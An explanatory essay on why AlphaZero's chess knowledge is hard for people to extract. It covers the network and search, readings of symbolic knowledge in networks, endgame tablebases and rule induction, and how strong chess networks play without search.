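# Why AlphaZero's chess knowledge is hard for people to extract

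## What it means to say that AlphaZero's network holds chess knowledge

AlphaZero is a computer program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself. DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory in London, announced it in December 2017. DeepMind gave it the rules of each game but no human games to study. After a few hours of training, it played chess better than Stockfish, a champion chess program that was already much stronger than any human. People had written Stockfish's chess knowledge rule by rule into its source code, where anyone can read it. AlphaZero's chess knowledge is held in a neural network as millions of numbers, which are the strengths of the connections between simple units, and nobody can read that knowledge from the numbers.

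People who write about AlphaZero often describe its network as a store of chess knowledge. A stronger version of this claim is that the network holds symbolic knowledge in connectionist form, meaning the kind of ideas found in chess books, stored in a way people can't read. The stronger claim doesn't seem to come from any single author. In *Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*, a study of AlphaZero in the board game Hex, Lovering, Forde and colleagues say that "researchers and game commentators" in general make a weaker claim, that the program uses concepts humans consider important. They add that it is unclear how the network captures these concepts. AI Impacts' *Do neural networks learn human concepts?* lists the general question as open.

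If AlphaZero's network holds chess knowledge, people should be able to extract that knowledge and teach it. Rather little of it has reached human players, so the claim needs a precise definition.

### From board to move

The network's input is a stack of 8×8 grids. For each board position, twelve grids mark where the pieces stand, one for each type of piece on each side, and two more record repetitions. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes an input of 119 grids, with fourteen for each of the last eight positions and seven for the side to move, castling rights and move counts. None of these grids marks weak pawns or exposed kings.

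Two outputs come back. The policy is a probability for each legal move. The value is a single number between −1 (a sure loss) and +1 (a sure win) that estimates the game's result. In between, the numbers pass through a chain of 20 blocks of computation, which count here as layers. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, write each step as

$$z_{d+1} = z_d + f_d(z_d)$$

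so every layer takes the list of numbers from the layer before and adds a correction to it. The numbers $z_d$ are the network's activations at layer $d$. They change with every position, whereas the weights, the connection strengths inside $f_d$, stay fixed once training ends. Researchers who hunt for chess concepts in the network hunt mostly in the activations.

AlphaZero does not simply play the policy's favourite move. It first runs a search, an exploration of possible continuations, by a method with the name Monte Carlo tree search. Each simulation starts at the current position and walks down a growing tree of moves and replies. At each position $s$ along the way it takes the move $a$ with the highest score on this formula, which Zahavy, Veeriah and colleagues (2023), in *Diversifying AI*, set out in full:

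$$Q(s,a) + C(s)\,P(s,a)\,\frac{\sqrt{N(s)}}{1+N(s,a)}$$

$Q(s,a)$ is the average value of the positions that the search has reached through move $a$. $P(s,a)$ is the policy's probability for the move. $N(s)$ counts the visits to the position, and $N(s,a)$ counts the times the search has tried $a$ from there. $C(s)$ sets the weight given to exploration and grows slowly as the search goes on. When the search reaches a position that is new to the tree, the network evaluates it. The policy supplies $P$ for the moves from that position, and the search uses the value to update every average along the path that led there.

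As an invented example, suppose the search has visited a position 100 times and $C$ is 1. An obvious recapture has a policy probability of 0.5, 80 visits and an average value of 0.10, so it scores 0.10 + 0.5 × 10/81, or about 0.16. An odd-looking sacrifice has a probability of 0.1, four visits and an average value of 0.05, so it scores 0.05 + 0.1 × 10/5, or 0.25. The next simulation therefore tries the sacrifice. If the sacrifice's policy probability were 0.01, it would score only 0.07 and the search would not try it next. The policy largely determines what the search examines early on, but the average values become the main influence as visits accumulate. *Chess AI* (2021) explains the formula the same way. When time runs out, AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits.

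AlphaZero's strength could come from its network or its search. The final version of *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, reports a 1,000-game match in which AlphaZero beat Stockfish 155 times, lost 6 games and drew the rest. AlphaZero examined about 60,000 positions a second, against Stockfish's 60 million. To win while examining a thousandth as many positions, it must have chosen them very well, and it uses the network to choose them. But according to Zahavy and colleagues, AlphaZero's strength falls by about 1,000 Elo points when it plays the policy's top move without searching. The difference between two players' Elo ratings predicts their score against each other. A 200-point lead corresponds to a 75% chance of winning, and a 1,000-point lead leaves the weaker player with almost no chance. Some of what looks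 like knowledge in AlphaZero's games is therefore calculation that it does during play and doesn't store.

### How the weights got their values

Training turns that gap between policy and search to use. The clearest account is in the paper on AlphaGo Zero, the Go-only program that came just before. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, observe that the search's move probabilities usually pick much stronger moves than the raw policy does, because the search has looked ahead. That makes the search a teacher that costs nothing to hire. The program plays a game against itself, running a search at every move (800 simulations each, in chess), and stores each position with the search's probabilities $\pi$ and the final result $z$. Then the training procedure adjusts the weights $\theta$ to reduce

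$$(z-v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term penalises a value $v$ that differs from the game's result, the second penalises a policy $p$ that differs from the search's choices, and the last keeps the weights small. Better weights make the search stronger, and the stronger search supplies better targets for further training. AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of chess training. The full run took nine hours and 44 million games, which were generated on 5,000 of Google's AI chips.

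The formula has no term for king safety or any other idea from chess books, and it does not reward storing anything in a form a person could follow. Any concept in the network is there because it helped predict results or the search's choices. Much of what the weights hold is presumably condensed calculation. If search after search found that a certain kind of sacrifice worked, the policy came to propose it without the search. The knowledge is also specific to chess. The same algorithm learned all three games, but as the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) points out, a network trained on chess cannot play Go well.

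### One chess fact in two forms

Chess players learn early that two bishops are worth a little more than a bishop and a knight. Each bishop is confined to squares of one colour, and the pair covers both.

Symbolic knowledge consists of explicit rules about named things, and the bishop pair is easy to express this way. McGrath and colleagues write it as a function of the position that equals 1 if the side to move has a bishop on each colour of square and 0 if it doesn't. The Stockfish of AlphaZero's day evaluated a position by adding up hand-written features, each multiplied by a weight. Silver and colleagues list the bishop pair among these features, along with material, mobility, pawn structure and king safety. The rule for the bishop pair amounts to a line such as "if the function equals 1, add half a pawn" (the half is only for illustration). A programmer can find that line and edit or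 delete it, and a teacher can read it to a class.

Like other connectionist systems, AlphaZero's network holds its knowledge in weights spread over many simple units, and it contains no line that assigns a value to the bishop pair. The two bishops enter as two 1s on the grid for that side's bishops, and the positions of the 1s determine whether the bishops stand on different colours. Later layers combine this with the pawns, the open diagonals and the rest of the board, and the network gives the position a somewhat higher value than it would if a knight replaced one bishop. An observer could make that swap in thousands of positions and average the change to estimate what the bishop pair is worth to AlphaZero, but the average would be the observer's summary, and no weight in the network need equal it. The weights that produce the change also affect how the network evaluates other features,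 so deleting them would not remove only its knowledge of the bishop pair.

A piece's value also changes from one position to the next. Human players know that bishops are stronger in open positions, and a rule-based program needs another rule for each such qualification. AlphaZero often gives up pieces for long-term advantage, and Silver and colleagues infer from this that it has "a more fluid, context-dependent positional evaluation" than its predecessors.

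AlphaZero's network could contain symbolic structure even though its numbers look like noise. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example. If A is 1, B is 2 and C is 3, the pair CA can be written as the vector [3, 1], which anyone can read. Stretching, rotating and shifting the whole space turns every pair into meaningless-looking decimals, and a person would never guess the structure from them. But the points keep their arrangement, and a network can easily undo the change.

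### Three ways to take the claim

The claim that AlphaZero's network stores symbolic knowledge in connectionist form could mean at least three things. These interpretations date back to a 1980s argument about minds.

Taken literally, it means that the network contains concepts and rules, encoded as vectors. This reading draws partly on the work of two critics of neural networks, the philosopher Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn, who argued in 1988 that thought must be made of symbols with reusable parts. *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands* (Goodale and Mascarenhas, 2026) summarizes their argument. Anyone who can understand "Ann introduced Bill to Claire" can also understand "Bill introduced Claire to Ann". A symbolic system can handle both sentences because it builds them from the same parts, while a network might in principle learn only one. Similarly,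 a chess player who sees that a rook on the e-file pins a knight to the king will see the same pin on the d-file. Fodor and Pylyshyn never denied that a network could do this. They wrote that one could "perfectly well implement a Classical architecture", in a passage quoted in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Legacy* (2025). Their objection was that the symbols would then explain the thinking, and the network would only be the mechanism that implements them. If AlphaZero's network worked this way, people could hope to learn chess from it by decoding the rules it contains.

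On the approximate reading, rules describe the network's behavior fairly well but never exactly. Paul Smolensky, a cognitive scientist who worked on neural networks, took this view of the mind in 1988. He compared the rules that people state to Newton's mechanics, which is accurate over a wide range even though a finer-grained process underlies it. As Goodale and Mascarenhas note, he also agreed with his opponents that a network needs considerable ingenuity to do what symbolic systems do automatically. To do this, he proposed combining a vector for each thing with a vector for the role it plays. If the approximate reading holds for AlphaZero, "two bishops are worth half a pawn" is a fair summary of its evaluations, and the exceptions do not come from undiscovered rules.

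On a deflationary reading, the network is a large function that predicts results, and its activations line up with human concepts only because those concepts are also related to who wins. The bishop pair would be a pattern that people see in the activations, with no part in producing the move. McCoy and colleagues' results lead them to reject a related view, that symbolic structure is unnecessary, though they acknowledge that the success of neural networks makes it tempting.

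Finding a concept such as the bishop pair in AlphaZero's activations does not show that the network uses it. The network takes the board position as input, and a powerful enough decoder could work out whether a player has the bishop pair from any layer that still carries the position. Researchers therefore use linear probes, which are deliberately weak decoders that can only take a weighted sum of the activations. Even so, McGrath and colleagues say that methods like theirs show correlation and not causation.

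Editing the network's activations is a more informative test. If some direction in activation space represents the bishop pair, researchers can push the activations along it, as though the side to move had acquired a second bishop, and check whether the value and the preferred moves change as a second bishop would change them. They should on the literal and approximate readings, but on the deflationary reading they should stay the same or change in ways unrelated to bishops. A similar test could be run for pins, since a literal concept of a pin ought to be the same vector, or a systematically related one, on every file and for both colours.

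Researchers can test the literal reading against the approximate one by replacing the network's own numbers with numbers computed from rules and seeing how well it still works. McCoy and colleagues, including Smolensky, did this outside chess. They trained ten small networks to reverse lists of letters, fitted an equation that builds a vector from each letter and its place in the list, and fed the equation's vectors to the part of the network that produces the answer. The networks' behaviour changed little. They found the same kind of structure in large language models working on arithmetic, logic, code and language, and replacing those models' vectors also changed their behaviour little. They could also edit the vectors. After they moved "clever" from the doctor to the lawyer inside the vector for "the clever doctor helped the lawyer", the model behaved as if the input had described a clever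 lawyer.

This is good evidence that a network with no symbols built in can end up with something very like them, but it is unclear how far the result carries over to chess. Reversing a list has an exact symbolic solution, which the experimenters knew before they started. Nobody has one for judging which side stands better in a chess position, so there is no equation to fit. A researcher can instead add rules one after another and measure the error that remains. If the error shrinks to almost nothing, that supports the literal reading. If it levels off at a size that still loses games, that supports the approximate reading, and one bad move in forty can be enough to lose. The answer may also differ across the network, which might represent being in check literally but "the initiative" only roughly.

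### What grandmasters can't say

It is unfair to compare AlphaZero's network with a chess book, because strong human players can't put everything they know into words either. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi called this kind of knowledge tacit. His standard example was recognising a face, which almost anyone can do but almost no one can explain. In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot published a study in which chess players thought aloud over unfamiliar positions. The grandmasters did not calculate much further ahead than ordinary experts, but they tended to look at good moves from the start. A grandmaster can give a sensible reason why a move is good, but a club player who memorised a thousand such reasons would still play at club level.

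Looking inside the network would not help either. *Looking forward* (2025) says that opening someone's head reveals neurons and no symbols. AlphaZero's network is more like a grandmaster who doesn't talk than a badly printed textbook. This makes its knowledge harder to extract, because a human expert can at least point at a square, give a second example or answer a follow-up question. ChessBase's *Winning starts with what you know* says that neural networks cannot yet explain themselves as people can, though researchers can probe their inner workings. This access partly compensates, because researchers can measure every activation and run the same position through the network a million times with one number altered, which they could not do with a grandmaster.

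*Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) represents human knowledge and machine knowledge as two overlapping circles. The bishop pair plausibly belongs in the overlap. The human-only part includes the puzzles that Zahavy and colleagues collected, which people can solve but strong engines misjudge, though such puzzles get rarer as engines improve. Schut and colleagues' example for the machine-only part is move 37 of the second game between AlphaGo, DeepMind's earlier Go program, and the champion Lee Sedol, which surprised both Lee and the commentators.

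How researchers define a concept determines which parts of AlphaZero's knowledge they can find. McGrath and colleagues define a concept as a function that someone writes down in advance, so they can find only knowledge that people and AlphaZero share. Schut and colleagues define it as a unit of knowledge, meaning information that is useful for some task and includes nothing irrelevant, and they require that one player can pass it to another. This definition allows for concepts that have no name, and it let them look for such concepts to teach to grandmasters. Drawing human and machine knowledge as overlapping circles makes knowledge look like a collection of separate items, which it may not be. Schut and colleagues also count new connections between familiar concepts as machine knowledge, so a grandmaster could know every concept in one of AlphaZero's plans and still never think of the plan.

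### Four tests

Saying that AlphaZero knows something about chess can mean several things, which four tests distinguish. The knowledge is readable if researchers can find it in the network's activations, and used if changing it there changes how AlphaZero plays. It is statable if someone can put it into words or a short rule, and usable if people who learn it play better.

Knowledge can pass one test and fail another. A network may carry information that has no effect on its moves. A concept may influence its moves but be hard to describe; Schut and colleagues found it difficult to label the concepts they identified without oversimplifying them. A rule with forty exceptions can be stated in full and still be useless to a player with two minutes left. A player might also improve by studying examples without ever being able to say what they learned, which is how much chess talent develops.

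Putting knowledge into words seems to have practical value, at least in farming. *The value of conceptual knowledge* (Davies and Sankar, 2026) cites an experiment in which farmers who received concepts along with data made more profitable decisions than farmers who received only the data. In the paper's mathematical model, concepts help people decide what to try next, and they help most when a few of them account for most of what happens. When every concept explains the same small share, knowing them doesn't help. Chess at AlphaZero's level could be of either kind. Stating its ideas would help players a great deal if it rests on a few large ones. But if it rests on tens of thousands of small ones, then even if each were readable from the network, used by it and statable in words, learning any one of them would make little noticeable difference to a player.

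## Endgame databases: perfect play that yields few usable rules

An endgame tablebase lets a computer play certain endgames perfectly without a neural network. If the network were the only obstacle between players and perfect chess, people should have no trouble learning from a tablebase. It is a file that lists every position with a given small set of pieces, along with the result under best play and usually the number of moves to checkmate. The computer plays by looking up the position, so nobody needs to probe the file to find what it contains or edit it to show that the contents affect play. The remaining questions are whether people can put the contents into words and whether they play better as a result.

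### Working backwards from checkmate

A computer builds a tablebase from the end of the game. It first generates every arrangement of the pieces. King and queen against king has about 37,000 of them, if rotations and reflections of the board count as one position. The computer gives distance 0 to all positions where Black is in checkmate. It gives distance 1 to those where White can move into one of these, distance 2 to those where every legal move by Black leads to a position at distance 1, and so on. If each side's moves count separately, the distance of a won position $p$ is

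$$d(p)=\begin{cases}1+\min_q d(q) & \text{if White is to move}\\ 1+\max_q d(q) & \text{if Black is to move}\end{cases}$$

Here $q$ runs over the positions one move away. White needs only one winning move and chooses the fastest, so the minimum covers only winning moves. Black loses only if every move loses, and then chooses the one that loses most slowly. When the computer can add no more labels, the positions not labeled as a win for either side are draws.

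Suppose White has a king on c5 and a queen on h7, and Black has a king on c8. White moves the king to c6. Black can go to b8, where the queen mates on b7, or to d8, where it mates on d7. The mates have distance 0, the positions just before them 1, the position after White's king move 2, and the starting position 3. The computer can find this win without the concept of "cutting off the king".

By 2005, programmers had built endgame databases covering all positions with up to six pieces, including the kings. A complete seven-piece set followed in 2018, with 424 trillion positions in 18.4 terabytes.

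Masters soon had trouble with these tables, even in an ending they thought they knew. Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Labs, computed the four million or so positions of king and queen against king and rook. The side with the queen nearly always has a win, and masters can ordinarily beat a human defender. In 1977, at a conference in Toronto, the International Masters Hans Berliner and Lawrence Day tried repeatedly to beat Thompson's table and could not. Van Emden and Vellino's *From Chinese Room to Human Window* quotes an account of the episode by the AI researcher Donald Michie. The two masters wanted to know the key ideas behind the defence, but Thompson had none to give them. Players at a tournament in New Jersey called the win "quite easy" and then failed again and again, according to ChessBase's *How God plays chess*.

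### Two bishops against a knight

In 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz published a defence for a lone knight against two bishops. The knight stands diagonally next to a corner square, such as on b7, with its king beside it. Theorists came to regard the ending as a draw, but some players still won it. In The Spectator's *Brace of bishops*, one of them describes a 1975 game in which he trapped the knight in 25 moves while having "no idea what the correct strategy was" beyond crowding Black into a corner.

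Thompson's tablebase of 1983 overturned the theory. The bishops win from all but a few elementary or unusual positions, though taking the knight can require 66 moves. That exceeds the limit of fifty moves without a capture or pawn move, after which a player can claim a draw. FIDE, the international chess federation, raised the limit to 75 for this ending and five others in 1988, then returned it to fifty in 1992.

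John Roycroft, the editor of the endgame magazine *EG*, set out to learn how the bishops win. *Semi-Automatic Methods of Knowledge Enhancement* (Michie and Hayes-Michie, 1988) reproduces his description of one of the longest wins, which he divided into five phases. White first takes up to a dozen moves to free a badly placed king or bishop. White then pushes Black out of the centre over about fourteen moves, and Black sets up the Kling and Horwitz defence. White breaks this defence in about eight moves by reaching one of only four positions that drive the black king out for good. The fourth phase lasts more than twenty moves, which Roycroft could describe only as fluid, difficult and found in no textbook, and at times of "excruciating slowness and mystery". White wins the knight in the last dozen moves. A player could learn the other four phases as a plan, but Roycroft's description of the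 fourth, the longest, mostly labels moves that he could not explain.

Roycroft was also the subject of an experiment. From October 1984 he studied two bishops against a knight with almost no access to the database, then took a test. He took another after a period of unlimited access, when he could look up the best moves and the remaining distance for any position. Michie and Hayes-Michie report that he achieved "at least partial mastery" but could not master the whole ending. He had played perfectly in an earlier test on rook against knight, another ending that nobody fully understood before its database existed. So a devoted specialist can learn from a tablebase, at least when the ending is simple enough. Two bishops against a knight seems to be near the limit of what such a specialist can learn.

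Michie's group then turned to the endgame of queen against two bishops. Roycroft sent thirteen masters and endgame analysts a 71-move win, with best play by both sides, and asked them to describe its main features. Only three replied. One saw no special phases, though he noticed that the queen often makes a sudden long move away from the bishops. Another divided the play at moves 5, 24 and 60. The third divided it after moves 10 and 43, and compared the queen to a dog driving sheep into a pen.

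The replies are a small, self-selected sample, and the ten people who did not reply may have been busy. But three experts found three different structures in the same moves. The one who divided the play at moves 5, 24 and 60 doubted his own answer. He suspected that the manoeuvres came in no organised order, and he asked "are they really there?" about the phases that people invent for teaching. He thought the best players could hardly foresee a tenth of the 70 moves.

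Larger tablebases hold much longer wins. In 1991 the American researcher Lewis Stiller found a six-piece position with rook and knight against two knights in which White needs 243 moves to force a decisive capture and 262 to force mate. With seven pieces the record is mate in 549. Tim Krabbé, a Dutch writer and chess player, said of Stiller's wins that a grandmaster understands the moves no better than someone who learned chess yesterday.

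### The human window

Michie concluded from the Toronto episode that a program can play perfectly and still be useless for teaching. He also worried about machines that people have to supervise. At the Hoogovens steelworks in the 1970s, operators could not follow what an automatic rolling mill was doing, so they stood back and intervened too late when it went wrong.

His remedy starts from a trade-off between memory and calculation, which van Emden and Vellino describe for the endgame of queen against rook. One extreme is the complete table. Anyone could look up a position in a printed copy, as in a telephone directory, and play the move beside it, but the table doesn't include the reason for the move. The other extreme is a tiny program that contains the rules of chess and searches to the end of the game. Its logic is easy to understand, but nobody could do the search in their head.

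Programs between these extremes use some memory and some calculation. A programmer can shrink the table by grouping positions that share a feature and call for the same move, or an expert can split the ending into stages, each with its own goal, such as driving the king to the edge, so that each stage needs only a short search. Michie's "human window" is the part of this range where a person can both understand the method and carry it out. Its width depends partly on human memory, since even a grandmaster knows only tens of thousands of patterns, and some tasks may have no window at all.

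### Rules from examples

The computer scientist Ross Quinlan tried to compress endgame tables automatically. His program ID3 turns examples into a decision tree, a branching series of questions that ends in a verdict. A person supplies the questions, such as whether the white king is in check. ID3 starts with a small sample of positions, each labeled with its answers to those questions and the correct verdict. It chooses the question that best separates wins from the rest, splits the sample by the answers and repeats the process on each part. It then tests the tree on the remaining positions, adds some of those the tree got wrong to the sample and builds a new tree, until the tree makes no mistakes.

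The trees worked well as programs. Shapiro (1983) reports in *The Role of Structured Induction in Expert Systems* that Quinlan's ran five times as efficiently as the best human-written rules. But people could not follow the trees. Shapiro, a doctoral student in Edinburgh who worked with Michie, found this in an ending where White has a pawn on a7, one step from becoming a queen, and Black has a rook. The task was to decide whether White, to move, wins. ID3 needed 36 questions and about 175 examples to classify all 209,718 legal positions correctly. The resulting trees averaged 96 nodes, counting both questions and verdicts, and the order of the questions was based on statistics rather than anything a chess player would think of.

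Shapiro then had people break the problem into parts before giving ID3 any examples. The main parts covered ways Black can delay the pawn's promotion, such as giving check or attacking two pieces at once. Each part got its own small tree, a single line of at most about seven questions. One tree covers a delay that arises only when the white king stands on a8 and blocks its own pawn. If the king is there, the reader checks whether the rook can safely reach the a-file or the eighth rank, then whether Black attacks the pawn, and finally whether one of a few special patterns is present. A yes to any of these questions means White does not win.

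This version needed only 61 examples, and it too became correct for every position. After four weeks, the rules were 99.1% accurate. After six more weeks, with the American master Danny Kopec supplying examples, they were still wrong for 15 positions. Once Shapiro had a database to check against, he fixed those in under two hours, because the program could print the reasons for each verdict. Ivan Bratko, a visiting Yugoslav computer scientist, devised a shorter form of these explanations.

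So this ending has a human window, but people supplied most of what makes the rules readable. When Shapiro gave ID3 the same 61 examples without the division into parts, its trees were right about 72% of the time, compared with 62% for calling every position a win. He estimated that the division supplied 84% of the rules' power to classify positions. The questions in the trees also hide some complexity. "Is there a skewer threat lurking?" is one line in a tree, but answering it requires looking several moves ahead. The rules also only show who wins, so a player who knows them still has to find the moves.

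There is little evidence that anyone learned from the rules. Shapiro knew nothing about the ending when he started, and by the later stages he could discuss it with Kopec as an equal. This is encouraging, but he had spent weeks building the rules, so he was not a typical pupil. He also thought the ending was too easy to be a real test. Roycroft assured him that the greatest experts could not explain rook and pawn against rook, which is common in real games, or even play it reliably.

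If no expert understands an ending, no one can divide the problem into parts for the machine, so it would have to invent the concepts too. Stephen Muggleton, a colleague of Michie's, wrote a program called CIGOL to try this. Michie and Hayes-Michie describe a session in which a user showed it two illegal positions with the kings diagonally next to each other, on c4 and d5 in one and on c5 and d6 in the other. CIGOL's first proposed rule was that any position with kings on those two files, and the rook where it was, must be illegal, which the user rejected. CIGOL then proposed a new relation that held between 4 and 5 and between 5 and 6, which the user, when prompted for a name, called "adjacent".

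The project hoped to teach people endings they could not understand unaided, such as queen against two bishops, but by its final report its program had invented only part of the idea of "next to". The researchers planned to test whether teenagers who did not know chess could work out from examples which positions were legal. This would have tested how people learn a simple concept, but not whether a machine's account of a hard ending makes them better players.

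### How much of the difficulty lies in chess

Masters could not explain how a perfectly played win worked, even with every move in front of them. They could read the database's moves directly, so part of the difficulty of learning from a perfect player must come from chess itself. That part would remain even if someone decoded every number in AlphaZero's network.

In one sense these endings have a very short description, since the rules of chess and the backward analysis fit in a small program that can regenerate the entire table. But there may be no short description that a person can apply at the board. Nobody has proved that none exists for queen against two bishops, though the few people who looked for a pattern did not find one.

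Tablebases may also make chess look less learnable than it is. They give the fastest win, which can depend on moves that only save a move or two, while a player just needs a procedure that works. They also treat every position separately. Van Emden and Vellino cite an estimate of 10<sup>50</sup> legal positions in the full game, far too many for AlphaZero's network to memorise, so the network must rely on regularities. Some of these may be easier to state than anything in a table, but they may equally be useful only to a network.

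People did learn from tablebases, by doing the generalising themselves. The English grandmaster John Nunn studied them in detail and wrote three books, on rook endings, minor-piece endings and endings without pawns. Other analysts published complete lists of positions in which whichever side has to move is worse off for it. Such positions are often the key to an ending. The Harvard mathematician Elkies (2001) credits the tables with a particularly significant contribution to the composing of endgame studies.

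Some of the most useful lessons are only a sentence long. The master who doubted his own phases thought the computer's main contribution to queen against two bishops was showing that the queen wins unless Black reaches one defensive set-up that analysts had known since the 1760s. He wrote that a player who knows this will try to win where he or she might once have agreed to a draw.

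## Playing without search: how much of the strength is knowledge

No tablebase exists for the full game, so AlphaZero has to combine its network's judgement with calculation during play. A person might learn some of that judgement but could not copy the calculation. In its first match against Stockfish, AlphaZero had one minute per move, enough to examine nearly five million positions at the speed Silver and colleagues report. How much people could gain from the network therefore depends partly on how good its judgement is without calculation.

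### Strength with the search switched off

The simplest way to remove the calculation is to play the policy's top move at once. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, ran a tournament that included AlphaZero in several forms. Its rating was 1,777 with the policy alone and 1,992 with the value alone, which still involves looking one move ahead, because the network evaluates the position after each legal move and the program picks the best. A search of 400 simulations, which would take AlphaZero less than a hundredth of a second at its match speed, raised the rating to 2,470.

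In *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, Braun (2026) trained a small AlphaZero-style network for two and a half days on a single machine with eight graphics chips. He then had it play Stockfish with different amounts of search, keeping the network unchanged.

| Simulations per move | Rating |
|---|---|
| None (policy only) | 1,658 |
| 100 | 2,456 |
| 1,000 | 2,925 |
| 10,000 | 3,114 |
| 100,000 | 3,251 |

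Half of the total gain comes from the first 100 simulations. A grandmaster with half an hour to think might look at 100 positions, though less accurately. The last 90,000 simulations, far more than any person could do, add only 137 points.

These numbers don't divide the program's strength into a share for knowledge and a share for calculation, because how much each simulation helps depends on how good the network is. An untrained AlphaZero runs the same search but plays more or less at random, since its network's choices of moves to search and evaluations of the resulting positions are arbitrary.

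### Turning calculation into judgement

Braun describes a typical case where search corrects the policy. The network at first favours a move that wins a pawn, but the search finds a dangerous reply. With invented numbers, suppose the policy gives the pawn capture a probability of 60% and a quiet retreat 10%. After 800 simulations, the capture has 80 visits and the retreat has 560. Training then pushes the policy towards 10% for the capture and 70% for the retreat.

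The changed weights also affect the network's output in every other position, so it becomes less likely to choose pawn captures wherever the board looks similar. The next time such a position arises, the search starts with the retreat and can spend its simulations on what happens afterwards. Training adds those results to the policy too, so the network's instant choice comes to reflect consequences much further ahead than any single search looked. Braun estimates that his training run carried out about 100 billion simulations, and their results ended up in 6.3 million weights.

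Training the policy discards much of what the search finds. The training target is only the share of visits each move received, so it leaves out any dangerous reply the search found, which is what a chess teacher would explain. The network may recompute some of this (Leela's network computes some future moves internally), but training does not require it to keep the reason for a move in a form people could read.

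### How much of a search fits in a network

Ruoss and colleagues wanted to know how closely a network could imitate a chess engine that searches, given enough examples. They took 10 million human games from Lichess, a free chess website, and had Stockfish spend a twentieth of a second on every legal move in every position. This produced 15.3 billion evaluations and would have taken one computer about 24 years. They then trained a transformer, the type of network behind large language models, with 270 million weights to predict Stockfish's evaluation of any move. To play, the program evaluates every legal move with the network and plays the one it rates highest.

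The network reached a rating of 2,895 against people on Lichess in blitz, where each player has only a few minutes. It also solved 95% of 10,000 puzzles, almost none of which were in its training data, so it can't just have memorised the answers. Against other programs on Lichess, however, its rating was only 2,299. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the gap arises because people resign lost games while programs play on, because the two groups rarely play each other and so their ratings may not be comparable, and because programs are better at punishing mistakes. In their own tournament, the network was rated about 400 points below the version of Stockfish that had supplied its training data.

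The model is given only the current position, not the earlier moves, so it cannot detect when a third repetition would make the game a draw. A chess master who looked through its games found occasional tactical mistakes. It also sometimes failed to finish off games it was winning easily. Its training data counted every forced mate as a 100% chance of winning, however many moves it took, so the model could switch between winning plans without completing any. The researchers fixed this by letting Stockfish choose among the top moves when all of them were winning. The rating of 2,895 therefore includes a little help from search, though only in positions that were already won.

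Leela's networks, which learn from the results of Leela's own searches, have since done slightly better. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) describes a transformer that treats the board as 64 squares and takes account of how pieces move between them. Without search, its policy reaches 2,374, compared with 2,299 on the same scale for Ruoss and colleagues' largest network, and it needs less than a fiftieth of the computation per move. Choosing moves by value instead brings it to 2,466. An older Leela network of almost the same size reaches only 2,096 with its policy. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) trained the new network further on games it played against itself without search, and gained about 17 points.

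The full engines, which use search, are much stronger. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) cites April 2026 ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela. These come from a list that rates only engines, so the 1,000-point gap between Leela with and without search is approximate. Better judgement still helps when the search is large. When Monroe and colleagues put the new network into the full engine, the engine gained over 100 points, and Leela later beat Stockfish in the final of a major computer tournament.

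People often say these search-free networks play at grandmaster strength. Miłosz and colleagues prefer "master", because the ratings come from fast online games or matches between engines, and nobody has tested such a network against people in games lasting several hours. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, put another Leela policy network on Lichess, where its ratings ranged from 2099 in blitz to 2306 in even faster games. It made some of its mistakes by dropping winning moves that it had found in earlier layers. Outside the online ratings, the only result against an opponent of stated strength is a 5–0 win over a human rated above 2100, reported in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026).

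The networks are weakest where a win depends on a long forced sequence. Miłosz and colleagues found that the new Leela network solved 99.9% of mate-in-one puzzles, 92.6% of mate-in-three puzzles and 58% of mate-in-five puzzles. Solving puzzles is only part of what it has learned. When they trained a copy on puzzles alone, its accuracy on a general set of puzzles rose from 93.9% to 96.8%, but its playing strength fell by about 260 points. The copy had presumably lost some of the judgement needed in quiet positions, which make up most of a game.

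So a person who absorbed all of the best network's instant judgement but never calculated would probably play like a master, which is not superhuman. People do calculate, however. In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, a search of 400 simulations raised a Leela network's rating from 2,292 to 2,858. A grandmaster who combined Leela's judgement with even a modest amount of accurate calculation might well be stronger than any human player so far.

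### What a master has stored

Strong human players also rely on a large store of quick judgements. De Groot's grandmasters calculated little further than ordinary experts, but he found a much clearer difference in memory. After seeing a position from a real game for about five seconds, masters could set it up again almost perfectly, while weaker players could not.

In *Perception in Chess*, Chase and Simon (1973) repeated the test with a master, a good amateur and a beginner. The master was Hans Berliner, who a few years later failed to beat Thompson's endgame table. On middlegame positions with about 25 pieces, he placed 16 correctly after one look, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the experimenters scattered the pieces at random, all three did worse than the beginner had done on real positions, and Berliner's advantage disappeared, so his memory was not better in general. In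 *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific random material generalizes across fields of expertise*, Sala and Gobet (2016) combined many such studies and found that experts keep some advantage even on random material, perhaps because a few familiar patterns turn up by chance.

Chase and Simon concluded that players remember groups of pieces, which they called chunks. A common one is a castled king with its pawns and a knight. If short-term memory holds about five items and each is a chunk of four or five pieces, a master can remember more than 20 pieces. To find where one chunk ended and the next began, they timed how quickly players put the pieces back. Pieces placed less than two seconds apart tended to attack or defend each other, or to be neighbours of the same colour. They argued that practice replaces slow reasoning with fast, unconscious perception. AlphaZero's training similarly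 replaces search with an instant policy. According to *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge*, some chunks also bring to mind the kinds of move that are likely to be good.

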